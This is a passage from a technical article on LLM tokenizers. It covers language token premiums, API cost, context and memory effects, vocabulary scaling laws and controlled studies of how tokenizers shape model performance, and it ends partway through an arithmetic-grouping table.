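The change from GPT-4's vocabulary to GPT-4o's is the clearest case of a developer reducing premiums. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives token counts for a short greeting in 20 languages with both vocabularies.

| Language | Old vocabulary | New vocabulary | Reduction factor |
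|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 4.4 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 3.5 |
| Tamil | 116 | 35 | 3.3 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 2.9 |
| Arabic | 53 | 26 | 2.0 |
| Russian | 39 | 23 | 1.7 |
| Vietnamese | 46 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chinese | 34 | 24 | 1.4 |
| German | 34 | 29 | 1.2 |
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.1 |

The gains also hold for text longer than a single greeting. Across the 2,009 sentences that Arimbur and colleagues used, the number of tokens fell by a factor of 4.3 for Gujarati and 3.1 for Hindi.

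OpenAI's list leaves out the languages that still have the highest premiums. Odia's premium fell from 12.48 to 5.01, which is still five times the English token count. Santali's rose from 12.76 to 13.72, mostly because Santali text now takes more tokens. Microsoft found reductions of about 79% for Malayalam and 38% for Kashmiri, but none for Manipuri. Arimbur and colleagues found that the premium for Manipuri in Bengali script fell by more than half, so the two tests may have used different scripts.

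The new vocabulary also changed which script is cheaper for Hindi, which many people type in Latin letters. Doing so took 60% fewer tokens than Devanagari with GPT-4's vocabulary, but takes 8% more with GPT-4o's.

OpenAI changed both the vocabulary size and the text used to train the tokenizer, so the before-and-after counts can't separate the effects of the two changes. Other tokenizers suggest that the choice of text matters more. Qwen2.5 has about 152,000 entries, roughly 50% more than GPT-4, but its Hindi premium is 4.43, only slightly below GPT-4's 4.78. Sarvam-1, an Indian model with only 68,000 entries, has a Hindi premium of 1.14. That premium is low partly because Sarvam-1 needs 17% more tokens than GPT-4o for English, but it still uses far fewer tokens than Qwen2.5 for Hindi.

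Qwen's result also shows how premiums spread when developers borrow vocabularies, since Alibaba built Qwen's vocabulary on top of OpenAI's. Churchill and Skiena's counts show the same pattern in two other models whose vocabularies include entries from GPT-4's.

| Language | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-4 | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.19 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
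| Vietnamese | 4.60 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Urdu | 6.33 | 4.43 | 4.43 | 3.13 | 1.68 |
| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 4.83 | 2.56 | 1.59 |
| Bengali | 9.70 | 5.89 | 5.89 | 5.85 | 1.72 |
| Telugu | 13.18 | 8.44 | 8.44 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
| Shan | 19.09 | 15.33 | 15.33 | 15.13 | 8.10 |

OLMo 2 has the same premium as GPT-4 in every row. The vocabulary entries Meta added for Llama 3 nearly halved the premium for Hindi but barely changed it for Bengali, Telugu or Shan. Extending a vocabulary lowers the inherited premium only for languages that get new entries.

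The same study's numbers for T5, an older Google model, are misleading. T5 appears to encode Chinese in 0.29 times as many tokens as English, probably because it turns whole stretches of Chinese into "unknown" tokens and loses the text. Churchill and Skiena suppose that T5's vocabulary must contain many Chinese characters, but their own analysis finds only ten three-byte characters in it.

As long as a developer reuses a vocabulary, its premiums for ordinary text can't change. GPT-6 Astra still has GPT-4o's merges, so an Odia sentence produces the same number of tokens on both models. Arimbur and colleagues compared the tokenizer files of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash with that of V3 and found the same vocabulary and merges, with differences only in the special tokens. Hindi therefore has a premium of 2.81 on all four DeepSeek models, and Odia 5.58.

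### One bill in three languages

Suppose a firm has 1,000 reports, each 8,000 tokens long in English, and asks GPT-5 to summarise each one in 1,000 tokens. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5. If the reports and summaries are in another language, the premium multiplies both parts of the bill:

bill = premium × (English input tokens × input price + English output tokens × output price)

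| | English | Hindi | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token premium | 1.00 | 1.57 | 5.01 |
| Input tokens | 8.00 million | 12.56 million | 40.08 million |
| Input cost | $10.00 | $15.70 | $50.10 |
| Output tokens | 1.00 million | 1.57 million | 5.01 million |
| Output cost | $10.00 | $15.70 | $50.10 |
| Total | $20.00 | $31.40 | $100.20 |

With GPT-4's vocabulary and the same prices, the Hindi bill would be about $97. The firm could cut the Odia bill to $60.10 by asking for the summaries in English, but English summaries would be of little use to a reader who knows only Odia.

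The calculation assumes that premiums measured on FLORES also hold for business reports. It also leaves out GPT-5's hidden reasoning, which is billed as output. If the model reasons in English regardless of the report's language, that part of the bill is the same for every language, and the ratio between the totals shrinks. Long instructions in English have the same effect.

### Are some languages simply wordier?

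Differences in text length explain little or none of the premiums for Swedish, Norwegian, Danish and Finnish. Silfverström found that the Swedish and Norwegian translations match the English originals in length to within 0.2%, counted in characters. The Danish text is 3% longer and the Finnish 6%, but their premiums are 38% and 56% even on the models where they are lowest.

Text length matters more in some other languages. In the counts by Petrov and colleagues, Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, needs 30% more characters than English. Its premium on GPT-4's vocabulary was 2.57, so tokenization roughly doubled the ratio to English. Translation may also add some length, because the FLORES sentences were originally written in English.

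Two experiments tested whether the premiums disappear when every language gets equal training data. Ahia and colleagues trained BPE tokenizers on parallel text, which has the same content in every language, with vocabulary sizes from 5,000 to 50,000. Token counts still differed between scripts at every size. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one of 97 languages, and also found that premiums varied widely when the amount of data and the vocabulary size were held equal. Unequal shares of training text therefore can't fully explain the premiums, and some languages are harder for BPE to compress.

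The large premiums may still be avoidable. Arnett and colleagues significantly reduced the differences by choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language. Premiums also vary widely between released tokenizers. Odia has a premium of 12.48 on GPT-4 and 5.01 on GPT-4o, but 1.43 on Sarvam-30B and 1.21 on MuRIL, a model for Indian languages. Santali has a premium of 13.72 on GPT-4o and 1.81 on Sarvam-30B. Since the language is the same in each comparison, most of the extra tokens must come from the vocabulary.

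### Do falling prices make the gap unimportant?

GPT-4o launched with both a lower price and a new vocabulary, but only the vocabulary narrowed the relative cost gap between languages. OpenAI charged half as much per token as for GPT-4 Turbo, which on its own would have halved the cost of the greeting in every language and left the ratio between languages unchanged. With the new vocabulary as well, the English greeting became 56% cheaper and the Hindi one 83% cheaper.

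The reply about prices is stronger when applied to the choice of model. Arimbur and colleagues estimate the monthly cost of a customer-support bot and find that an English conversation costs 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B. Price differences between models can therefore be larger than most token premiums, and a customer may save more by switching models than by switching languages. However, the estimate does not account for answer quality.

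GPT-5 mini has the same vocabulary as GPT-5 and costs a fifth as much for both input and output. The Odia reports would cost $20.04 on GPT-5 mini, almost exactly what the English reports cost on GPT-5, so a customer working in Odia would have to use the smaller model to match the English price.

Lower prices per token don't necessarily mean lower bills, either. Colliander (2026), in *Ingen vet vad AI kommer kosta* ("Nobody knows what AI will cost"), reports that companies' AI costs are soaring and that they struggle to predict how many tokens they will use. A premium of 1.5 may amount to pennies for someone who asks a few questions a day, but a premium of 5 multiplies a large and growing expense for a company that runs a service in Odia. Price cuts also don't reduce the space that the extra tokens take up in the model's context.

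## How does a vocabulary set context length, speed and memory?

A model's context window is the most text it can handle at once, usually including its own reply. Developers state the window in tokens, so the amount of text that fits depends on the tokenizer. A larger vocabulary usually lets the model fit more text into the same window and write a reply in fewer steps, but it also adds weights and makes each step slower.

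### What fits in a million tokens

*One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Qwen3.8-27B, an open Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters, averages 4.35 bytes per token in English and 3.84 in Chinese. The Finnish estimate uses Silfverström's premium of 1.62 for Qwen 3.8 Max and assumes that the two models share a tokenizer. The table applies these figures to a window of one million tokens and converts Chinese and Finnish text lengths to their English equivalents, using the length ratios from the translated FLORES sentences.

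| Language | Characters that fit | Length of the same content in English | Share of the English window |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.35 million | 4.35 million | 100% |
| Chinese | about 1.4 million | about 4.2 million | 96% |
| Finnish | about 2.8 million | about 2.7 million | 62% |

The window holds twice as many characters of Finnish as of Chinese, but much less content. The Chinese row is the roughest estimate, because it combines bytes per token from Wikipedia with length ratios from FLORES. On Kimi K3.1 Pro, where the Finnish premium is 2.00, a million tokens of Finnish hold as much content as 500,000 tokens of English. On o200k_base, where the Santali premium is 13.72, a million tokens of Santali hold as much as 73,000 tokens of English.

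A new tokenizer can also reduce how much text fits in a context window, even if the window's token limit stays the same. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens hold about 555,000 words with the tokenizer it introduced in Claude Opus 4.7, compared with about 750,000 words on earlier models.

### What extra tokens cost

A model normally writes one token per step, so a Finnish reply with a premium of 1.62 takes 1.62 times as many steps as the same reply in English. Some models have a small extra component that drafts several tokens ahead, which reduces the number of steps, but a longer sequence still has more tokens to draft and check.

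Memory grows at the same rate. In a full-attention layer, the model compares each token with all earlier ones, and for this it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it has read. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8-27B lists 16 such layers, each with 4 key-value heads of 256 numbers:

stored numbers per token = 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 = 32,768

At two bytes per number, that is 65,536 bytes per token. A full window of a million tokens would take 65.5 GB, more than the model's weights at the same precision (54 GB).

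The computation in full attention grows with the square of the token count, because n tokens make about n²/2 pairs to compare. A text split into 1.62 times as many tokens therefore needs 1.62² = 2.62 times as many comparisons. The rest of the network does a fixed amount of work per token, so the effect on total computation depends on how many layers use full attention.

Qwen3.8-27B is a hybrid model in which 16 of the 64 layers use full attention and the other 48 use Gated DeltaNet, which condenses the earlier text into a state of fixed size. In those 48 layers, the computation per token and the total memory don't grow with the length of the text. The table shows the estimated effect for a document of 100,000 tokens in English, counting two operations per weight outside the vocabulary and 24,576 operations per pair of tokens in each full-attention layer.

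| | English | Finnish | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100,000 | 162,000 | 1.62 |
| Stored keys and values | 6.6 GB | 10.6 GB | 1.62 |
| Pairs of tokens per full-attention layer | 5.0 billion | 13.1 billion | 2.62 |
| Operations to read the document if all 64 layers used full attention | 12.7 × 10¹⁵ | 28.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.24 |
| Operations with 16 full-attention layers | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 13.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.91 |

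Operation counts predict running time only roughly. When Zhang and colleagues converted this model to read single bytes, a 65,536-byte Chinese text needed 3.84 times as many tokens. The same formula predicts 4.5 times as much computation, but reading the text took 6.5 times as long.

Sparse attention weakens the quadratic effect further, because each token attends to only a selected part of the earlier text. The hosting company Vultr describes Qwen3.8 Flash Next, a larger model in the same series, as combining sparse attention with Gated DeltaNet. If the selection has a fixed size, the attention computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, apart from the work of selecting tokens. Even then, the Finnish document takes at least 1.62 times as much computation as the English one.

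### What extra vocabulary costs

A model with a vocabulary of V tokens and width d needs an embedding matrix and an output matrix of V × d weights each, or 2Vd in total. In Qwen3.8-27B, each matrix has 248,320 × 5,120 = 1.27 billion weights, so the two have 2.54 billion.

The same vocabulary takes up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. In *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization*, Mittal, Gubrani and Kakollu (2026) trained three models that differ only in vocabulary size. Each has a width of 2,048 and about 1.21 billion weights outside the two vocabulary matrices.

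| Model | Vocabulary | Weights in the two matrices | Other weights | Vocabulary's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 2.54 billion | 24.4 billion | 9% |
| Small model | 16,384 | 0.07 billion | 1.21 billion | 5% |
| Small model | 65,536 | 0.27 billion | 1.21 billion | 18% |
| Small model | 262,144 | 1.07 billion | 1.21 billion | 47% |

If the small model used Qwen's vocabulary, the matrices would add 1.02 billion weights, 46% of the total. Using one matrix for both embedding and scoring would cut that to 0.51 billion, or 30%. It would not reduce the computation needed for prediction, because the model would still have to score all 248,320 tokens at every step. Scoring adds about 5% to the computation per generated token in the 27-billion model and about 42% in the small one. Embedding takes almost no computation, since the model only looks up one row per token.

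Whether longer tokens make up for slower steps also depends on how many users a server handles at once. The chip reads the whole output matrix from memory at each step, but a server generating replies for 64 users together reads it only once for all of them. Mittal and colleagues timed steps on a very small model with a width of 512. For a single user, a step took 682 microseconds with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and 870 with 262,144. The larger vocabulary averaged 5.19 characters per token instead of 4.00, so the time per character was almost the same, at 168 microseconds compared with 171. The best vocabulary size for a single user was about 32,000.

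For 64 simultaneous users, the best vocabulary size was larger, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. Its main result is 524,000, while its table of lifetime costs gives 131,000 even when the cost of running the model outweighs everything else. It also reports both 3.9 and 61 microseconds for the same output step. A larger optimum follows from how the hardware works, but its exact value is doubtful.

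Sharing one vocabulary across a model family therefore puts the small models at a disadvantage in two ways. Vocabulary weights make up a larger share of their parameters, and they are the models people are most likely to run on a laptop or phone, where each read of the output matrix serves only one user.

### A scaling law for vocabulary size

In *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked for the vocabulary size that gives the best model for a fixed amount of training computation. They expected an optimum because adding tokens shortens the text a lot at first, but later additions shorten it less and are too rare for the model to learn well. They trained models with vocabularies of 4,000 to 96,000 tokens and with 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters outside the vocabulary. They compared the models by how much each improved on a baseline that predicts tokens only from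 how common they are.

Three methods of estimating the best vocabulary size gave similar answers: comparing models trained with equal computation, calculating which size needs the least computation to reach a given loss, and fitting a formula for the loss. The number of vocabulary weights should grow roughly as the 0.83 power of the number of other weights, so a model with ten times as many other weights should have about 6.8 times as many vocabulary weights. Larger models are also wider, so each token takes more weights, and the number of tokens should grow more slowly than the number of vocabulary weights.

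| Parameters outside the vocabulary | Predicted best vocabulary |
|---|---|
| 3 billion | 37,000–43,000 |
| 7 billion | 60,000–67,000 |
| 70 billion | 212,000–231,000 |
| 300 billion | 356,000–389,000 |

By this estimate, the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, should have had a vocabulary of at least 216,000 tokens instead of 32,000. But the estimate is an extrapolation, because that model is about 60 times larger than any used to fit the law. The direct tests used models of up to 3 billion parameters and changed the vocabulary only slightly. Increasing it from 32,000 to 43,000 tokens raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 50.3% to 51.6%.

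Mittal and colleagues present their own small models as support for the law because the model with a 65,536-token vocabulary had the lowest bits per byte (1.387, compared with 1.399 and 1.397 for the other two). But they trained each model on only about 160 million tokens, far too few to show which vocabulary is best for a fully trained model.

### A larger vocabulary for reading only

The output matrix takes more compute to run than the input matrix, so *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) enlarges only the input side. The tokenizer stays the same, but at each token the model also looks up one vector for the last two tokens and another for the last three. At "long" in "in the long run", it adds the vectors for "long", "the long" and "in the long". There are billions of possible pairs, so the method uses a table of limited size in which different groups can share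 a row.

A 400-million-parameter model with an input table of 12.8 million entries reached the same training loss as an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters. In a separate series of runs, each tenfold increase in the table's size lowered the loss by about 0.026. The larger table slowed training by 4.6% on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% on a 7-billion-parameter one. It also needs more storage, adding 13.1 billion weights to the smaller model and 26.3 billion to the larger. However, the model uses only a few rows at a time, and the table can sit in ordinary computer memory. Benchmark scores rose modestly, by 1.4 and 0.7 percentage points.

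Huang and colleagues also tested input and output separately on an artificial language with three characters. Grouping input characters in threes helped models of every size, but grouping output characters in threes helped a model with 85 million parameters and hurt one with 2.4 million. This is another reason a large shared vocabulary may suit small models badly.

Released models already use the technique. Vultr lists Qwen3.8 Flash Next as having 51 billion parameters in such embeddings and 125 billion others. With this technique, a developer can keep an old tokenizer and still give the model a much larger input vocabulary. The text still takes up the same number of tokens, so the context window holds no more of it than before.

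### Longer tokens from the same number of entries

SuperBPE encodes text in fewer tokens by letting tokens cross spaces. Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) found in *SuperBPE* that ordinary BPE averages about 4.45 bytes per token with a vocabulary of 200,000. It could not exceed 4.68 bytes per token even with an unlimited vocabulary, because that is the average length of a word in their test text. SuperBPE passed that limit with a vocabulary of about 12,000 and reached 6.63 bytes per token with 200,000.

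They then trained models with 8 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for each. They gave each model the same context in bytes, which came to 4,096 tokens for BPE and 3,000 for the best SuperBPE model, so that longer tokens wouldn't fit more text into the context. The SuperBPE model averaged 43.8% on 30 tasks, against 39.8% for BPE, and needed 27% fewer tokens for the same text.

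The average gain came mostly from the 12 multiple-choice tasks, where it was almost 10 points. On the other 18 tasks it averaged only 0.3. The BPE model scored close to chance on several of the multiple-choice tests, so some of the gain may come from the SuperBPE model learning the answer format earlier. The savings in tokens are much more certain than the gain in ability. Bits per byte was slightly worse with SuperBPE (0.7482, compared with 0.7465), and the tokenizer that compressed text most did not produce the best model.

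### Evidence against ever larger vocabularies

The largest study since then reaches a different conclusion from Tao and colleagues. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 models that group bytes into longer units inside the network, which let them set the average unit length without changing the vocabulary. They also trained 320 models with ordinary tokenizers.

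The optimal amount of training data stayed close to 60 bytes of English per parameter, regardless of token length. The usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter therefore holds only for tokenizers with a typical compression rate. A developer who switches to longer tokens but keeps the old rule would train on more text than is optimal for that budget.

The best token length fell slowly as training budgets grew, from 3.69 bytes at 10²⁰ operations to 3.33 at 2 × 10²¹. In a test with ordinary BPE, Limisiewicz and colleagues disabled 90% of Llama 3's 128,000-token vocabulary, which shortened the average token from 4.57 to 3.71 bytes. The full vocabulary did better at small budgets, but the reduced vocabulary did slightly better at the largest, with 0.8466 bits per byte against 0.8479. The researchers suggest that shorter tokens help because the model does more computation on the same text.

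Much of the disagreement comes from how the experiments were designed. In the 2024 study by Tao and colleagues, a larger vocabulary also meant larger matrices, which add proportionally more to a small model than to a large one. That alone makes the best vocabulary size increase with model size. The study also gave every model the same context in tokens, so models with longer tokens saw more text before each prediction. Limisiewicz and colleagues removed both effects, which makes their experiment the better test of token length. But a developer choosing a BPE vocabulary still has to account for the matrices, so the 2024 study also answers a practical question.

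Neither result is conclusive for the largest models. The biggest budget in the 2026 study is about 350 times smaller than the one Tao and colleagues assume for a 70-billion-parameter model, and the reduced vocabulary's advantage is tiny. Shorter tokens also make a model more expensive to run, and Limisiewicz and colleagues recommend longer ones when that cost matters.

### Does a vocabulary become too small for the next generation?

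Under a 2024 scaling law for vocabulary size, a vocabulary kept from an earlier model is often too small for a larger successor. OpenAI kept GPT-2's 50,257 tokens for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, but the law's recommended minimum is 237,000 tokens for a model with 130 billion. By the same law, the 200,019 tokens of o200k_base would suit a model with a little under 70 billion parameters.

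For English, keeping a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens loses little. Liu and colleagues found that an unlimited vocabulary would reduce the number of tokens in a text by at most 5% if tokens still stopped at spaces. Letting tokens span spaces reduced it by up to a third without enlarging the vocabulary. An inherited pretokenization rule can therefore limit a new model more than the inherited vocabulary size does.

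Languages other than English have more to gain from new vocabulary entries. Limisiewicz and colleagues estimate that the best token length is 8.09 bytes for Hindi and 3.71 for English. They find that the Llama 3 and Qwen3 tokenizers produce tokens that are shorter than this in Hindi but longer than necessary in English.

Small models in a new generation can instead have too large a vocabulary. Under the 2024 law, a model with 3 billion parameters should have a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens, less than a sixth the size of the current Qwen vocabulary.

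## Does the tokenizer change what a model can do?

A tokenizer can make a task impossible. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google's T5, whose tokenizer cannot represent curly braces, making it a poor fit for many programming languages. Byte-level tokenizers can represent any text, so most current models avoid this failure. The choice between two tokenizers that can both represent the text matters less. In controlled experiments with small models, it changes average scores on English tests by a few percentage points and has a larger and more lasting effect on translation.

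### Why released models cannot settle the question

Qwen3 and Llama 3 differ in architecture, training text and length of training as well as in vocabulary. If Qwen3 beats Llama 3 on a Turkish exam, its vocabulary may be the reason, but nobody outside the companies can separate that cause from the others.

Statistical comparisons of models offer only limited evidence on this question. *TokLens* (2026) compares released models and finds that no tokenizer measure predicts English scores after accounting for model size. On a multilingual test, models do better in languages where their tokenizers keep more words whole. But a developer who wants a model to be good at Japanese will probably put more Japanese into both the tokenizer corpus and the training text, and either could raise the score. The study describes its evidence as correlational and partly confounded with training data.

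A controlled comparison trains new models from scratch with different tokenizers but the same architecture, source of training text and training settings. Altıntaş and colleagues also matched the random starting values. They merged the vocabularies of 14 tokenizers into one list and gave each distinct string one row of starting values, so a token shared by several models began with the same values in all of them.

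The 14 models in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) each have about a billion parameters outside the vocabulary matrices, but between 1.3 and 2.3 billion in total, because those matrices differ in size. The extra parameters don't seem to decide the results, since the three models with vocabularies of around 256,000 tokens are spread across the ranking.

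A faulty tokenizer can also distort a comparison. Meister found that three of the tokenizers in *TokEval* silently deleted 32 of the 256 byte values. Their models appeared unusually good at predicting code because their scores didn't count the deleted bytes. When Meister retrained one of these models with all 256 values, its result worsened from 0.371 to 0.399 bits per byte. *Tokenizer ablations*, the release notes for 220 models from this and related studies, mentions a different fault, which broke up Bengali, Tamil, Thai and Arabic text. The release excludes the models affected by that fault.

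### Equal tokens or equal text?

Researchers also have to decide what "the same amount of training" means. Altıntaş and colleagues gave every model about 100 billion tokens. That came to about 100 GB of text for ByT5, which reads single bytes, and 471 GB for Google's Gemma 2 tokenizer. A good result for Gemma's tokenizer could therefore come partly from the extra text.

Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text Compression*, instead trained every model on the same English text, which is 100 billion tokens long with GPT-2's tokenizer. A model with shorter tokens therefore has more of them to process and uses more computation.

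Training models on equal numbers of tokens is better for a developer with a fixed budget, since most of the cost of training depends on the number of tokens. Training them on equal amounts of text is better for testing whether the way a tokenizer splits text changes what a model learns from it. To check their choice, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text. The change affected accuracy on ordinary questions but did not explain the differences in how well models handled altered text.

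Meister's design is harder to classify. The release notes give one token budget for each group of models, such as 20 billion for those trained on mathematics and code, but also state that all models in a group saw the same documents. These can't both be exactly true if the tokenizers compress text differently. Most likely, the models in each group were trained on the documents in the same order, and training stopped after the same number of tokens.

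### Fourteen tokenizers and altered text

The TokSuite experiment used tokenizers from existing models, including those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, and Mistral's Tekken tokenizer. The training text was 40 billion tokens of English and 15 billion each of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

The test starts from 40 simple completions, such as "The capital of France is", which almost all the models get right. Native speakers translated them and then altered them in ways that occur in real use. They typed Turkish as if on an English keyboard, so that ş became s, wrote Chinese in Latin letters, added or left out optional vowel marks in Farsi, and put in typing errors. Another 20 questions on arithmetic and 44 on science and technology bring in LaTeX formulas and diagrams. The whole test has about 5,000 items, and the score is the share of accuracy that a model loses:

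relative drop = (accuracy on original − accuracy on altered text) ÷ accuracy on original

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a relative drop of 25%. The table gives five of the eleven categories and the average over all eleven. "Input" covers foreign keyboards and romanised text, and "noise" covers typing errors, scanning errors, spacing and look-alike letters.

| Tokenizer | Input, non-English | Noise, English | Noise, non-English | Science notation | Styled Unicode letters | Average |
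|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 23% | 10% | 18% | 10% | 51% | 17% |
| XGLM | 34% | 12% | 22% | 29% | 11% | 22% |
| BLOOM | 30% | 18% | 18% | 11% | 57% | 22% |
| ByT5 | 30% | 14% | 18% | 29% | 53% | 22% |
| Comma | 28% | 11% | 20% | 29% | 61% | 22% |
| mBERT | 33% | 18% | 22% | 22% | 61% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 16% | 19% | 33% | 55% | 24% |
| GPT-2 | 34% | 14% | 21% | 35% | 53% | 25% |
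| Phi-3 | 33% | 17% | 21% | 22% | 55% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 | 32% | 16% | 25% | 36% | 57% | 26% |
| Qwen3 | 36% | 16% | 23% | 29% | 57% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 | 33% | 15% | 24% | 30% | 59% | 26% |
| Aya | 31% | 19% | 25% | 38% | 58% | 26% |
| Tekken | 33% | 14% | 21% | 43% | 54% | 27% |

Small errors can change every token in a phrase. If a writer leaves out the space in the Turkish "gün sayısı" (number of days), the Llama 3.2 tokenizer produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", none of which matches either original word. ByT5's input loses one byte, and the other bytes stay the same.

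TokenMonster did best, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and comes entirely from English text. Many tokenizers have separate entries for "hello" with and without a space in front. TokenMonster treats such variants alike, and Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency is why it did best. But its lead is less secure than it looks in the table, because its model was also less accurate on the unaltered questions. On a multiple-choice test, a model that starts with a lower score can lose fewer points before it falls to chance.

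XGLM ranks second because of one category, decorative Unicode letters. Its tokenizer converts them to plain letters before splitting the text, so they barely affect the model's performance, but the model can't output them either. Its average drop over the other ten categories is 23%, about the same as for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2.

The remaining tokenizers have similar average drops, including 25% for GPT-2's, from 2019, and 24% for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's vocabulary encodes Hindi in a third as many tokens as GPT-4's, but it made hardly any difference to robustness in these five languages.

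Altıntaş and colleagues also trained models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters using the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. Their average drops were 26%, 26% and 22%. They conclude that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than scale does, but that is too strong, because the drop shrank by four points between 1 and 7 billion parameters, nearly as much as the five-point gap between XGLM and Tekken. Even so, much larger commercial-scale models trained for far longer did only modestly better on the test, so scale does not remove the problem.

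On ordinary benchmarks, Lopardo and colleagues found a gap of 4.5 percentage points between the best and worst of the 14 models, averaged over the five languages. The gap ranged from 3.4 to 8.0 points depending on the language, and reached 46 points on one test of analogies. Some of the gap is due to chance, since the best and worst of 14 training runs would differ somewhat even with identical tokenizers.

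### English tasks and translation

Lotz and colleagues asked whether a tokenizer that helps a small model also helps a larger one. With each of six tokenizers, they trained models of about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions in English, then fine-tuned them to summarise English news and to translate between English and Czech, German, Russian and Chinese. In the table, reasoning is the average accuracy on four of the multiple-choice tests, and translation error is an automatic score where lower is better.

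| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Reasoning, 350M | Reasoning, 2.7B | Translation error, 350M | Translation error, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 256,000 | 49.2% | 56.0% | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 and Phi-3-mini | 32,000 | 48.0% | 54.7% | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4 | 100,000 | 48.9% | 55.9% | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Falcon | 65,000 | 48.7% | 56.3% | 10.7 | 8.2 |
| GPT-NeoX | 50,000 | 48.8% | 55.6% | 11.3 | 8.7 |
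| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 49.0% | 55.3% | 14.5 | 9.6 |

In English, all six tokenizers are within 1.6 points of each other at either model size, while the larger models are 6 to 8 points better than the small ones. The tokenizer rankings at the two sizes show no reliable relationship in English or in summarisation. In translation, the ranking is the same at both sizes except that the Falcon and GPT-4 tokenizers swap places.

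The small model with the Aya 23 tokenizer translates better than the large model with the GPT-2 tokenizer. The small Aya 23 model has 566 million parameters, more than the other small models (the one with the GPT-2 tokenizer has 356 million), but the large model has nearly five times as many. Vocabulary size alone does not explain the ranking, because Llama 2's tokenizer, with 32,000 entries, ranks above GPT-4's, with 100,000.

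The models had seen mostly English before fine-tuning, so the experiment measures how well a tokenizer lets a model pick up new languages. A model trained on plenty of Russian and Chinese from the start might depend less on its tokenizer. The gap between the best and worst tokenizer also shrank with scale, from 5.8 to 2.8. Lotz and colleagues trained each model only once, which makes the small English differences especially hard to interpret.

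### Mathematics and code

Meister trained models with 1.27 billion parameters on half mathematics and half code, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python exercises. All but the last two tokenizers in the table are Meister's own and have about 128,000 entries each. MinGram is a recent method related to unigram.

| Tokenizer | MBPP | HumanEval | GSM8K |
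|---|---|---|---|
| BPE, GPT-4o's pretokenization | 17.4% | 16.5% | 19.8% |
| BPE, same, but digits grouped from the right | 7.2% | 15.2% | 23.4% |
| BPE, pretokenization modelled on Claude's | 25.0% | 17.1% | 22.7% |
| Unigram, GPT-4o's pretokenization | 0.0% | 13.4% | 18.7% |
| MinGram, tokens may cross line breaks | 1.6% | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| MinGram, tokens stop at line breaks | 21.6% | 15.2% | 23.5% |
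| Mistral NeMo | 0.0% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8.2% | 17.1% | 23.3% |

The MBPP scores range from 0% to 25%, and most of the spread seems to come from how the tokenizers handle line breaks. Models whose tokenizers have entries that join a punctuation mark to the line break after it averaged 7.5%, while the others averaged 22.6%. The two MinGram tokenizers differ only in whether tokens may cross a line break, and their scores are 20 points apart.

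Retraining the same model with a new random seed moves its MBPP score by about 6 points, so smaller gaps in that column mean little. The line-break effect is larger and appears across many models. It probably reflects the layout of MBPP's exercises more than programming ability, because HumanEval scores hardly change. The test model with Mistral NeMo's tokenizer also scored zero on MBPP, yet Mistral's own models write Python with that tokenizer. A small model with little training can fail at a format that a larger one learns to handle.

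In *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*, Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024) likewise found that vocabulary size, pretokenization and the tokenizer's training data can all affect code generation.

No one can yet reliably predict from a tokenizer how good a model it will produce. Meister fitted a formula that predicts bits per byte from properties of the tokenizer. The formula ranked Llama 3's tokenizer first out of 40, but the model trained with it came 21st. Lopardo and colleagues tried 29 measures on 159 models, including 45 of the 54 models from an earlier study, and found none that worked across languages, tasks and groups of models. Pairs of measures did little better.

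### Adding numbers in groups of digits

The tokenizer's effect on a few abilities can be traced step by step. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives several examples in a lecture published in written form as *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), attributing poor arithmetic, weakness in languages other than English and GPT-2's trouble with Python to tokenization.

The table splits the sum 12345 + 6789 = 19134 in three ways.

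| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threes from the left | 123, 45 | 678, 9 | 191, 34 |
| Threes from the right | 12, 345 | 6, 789 | 19, 134 |
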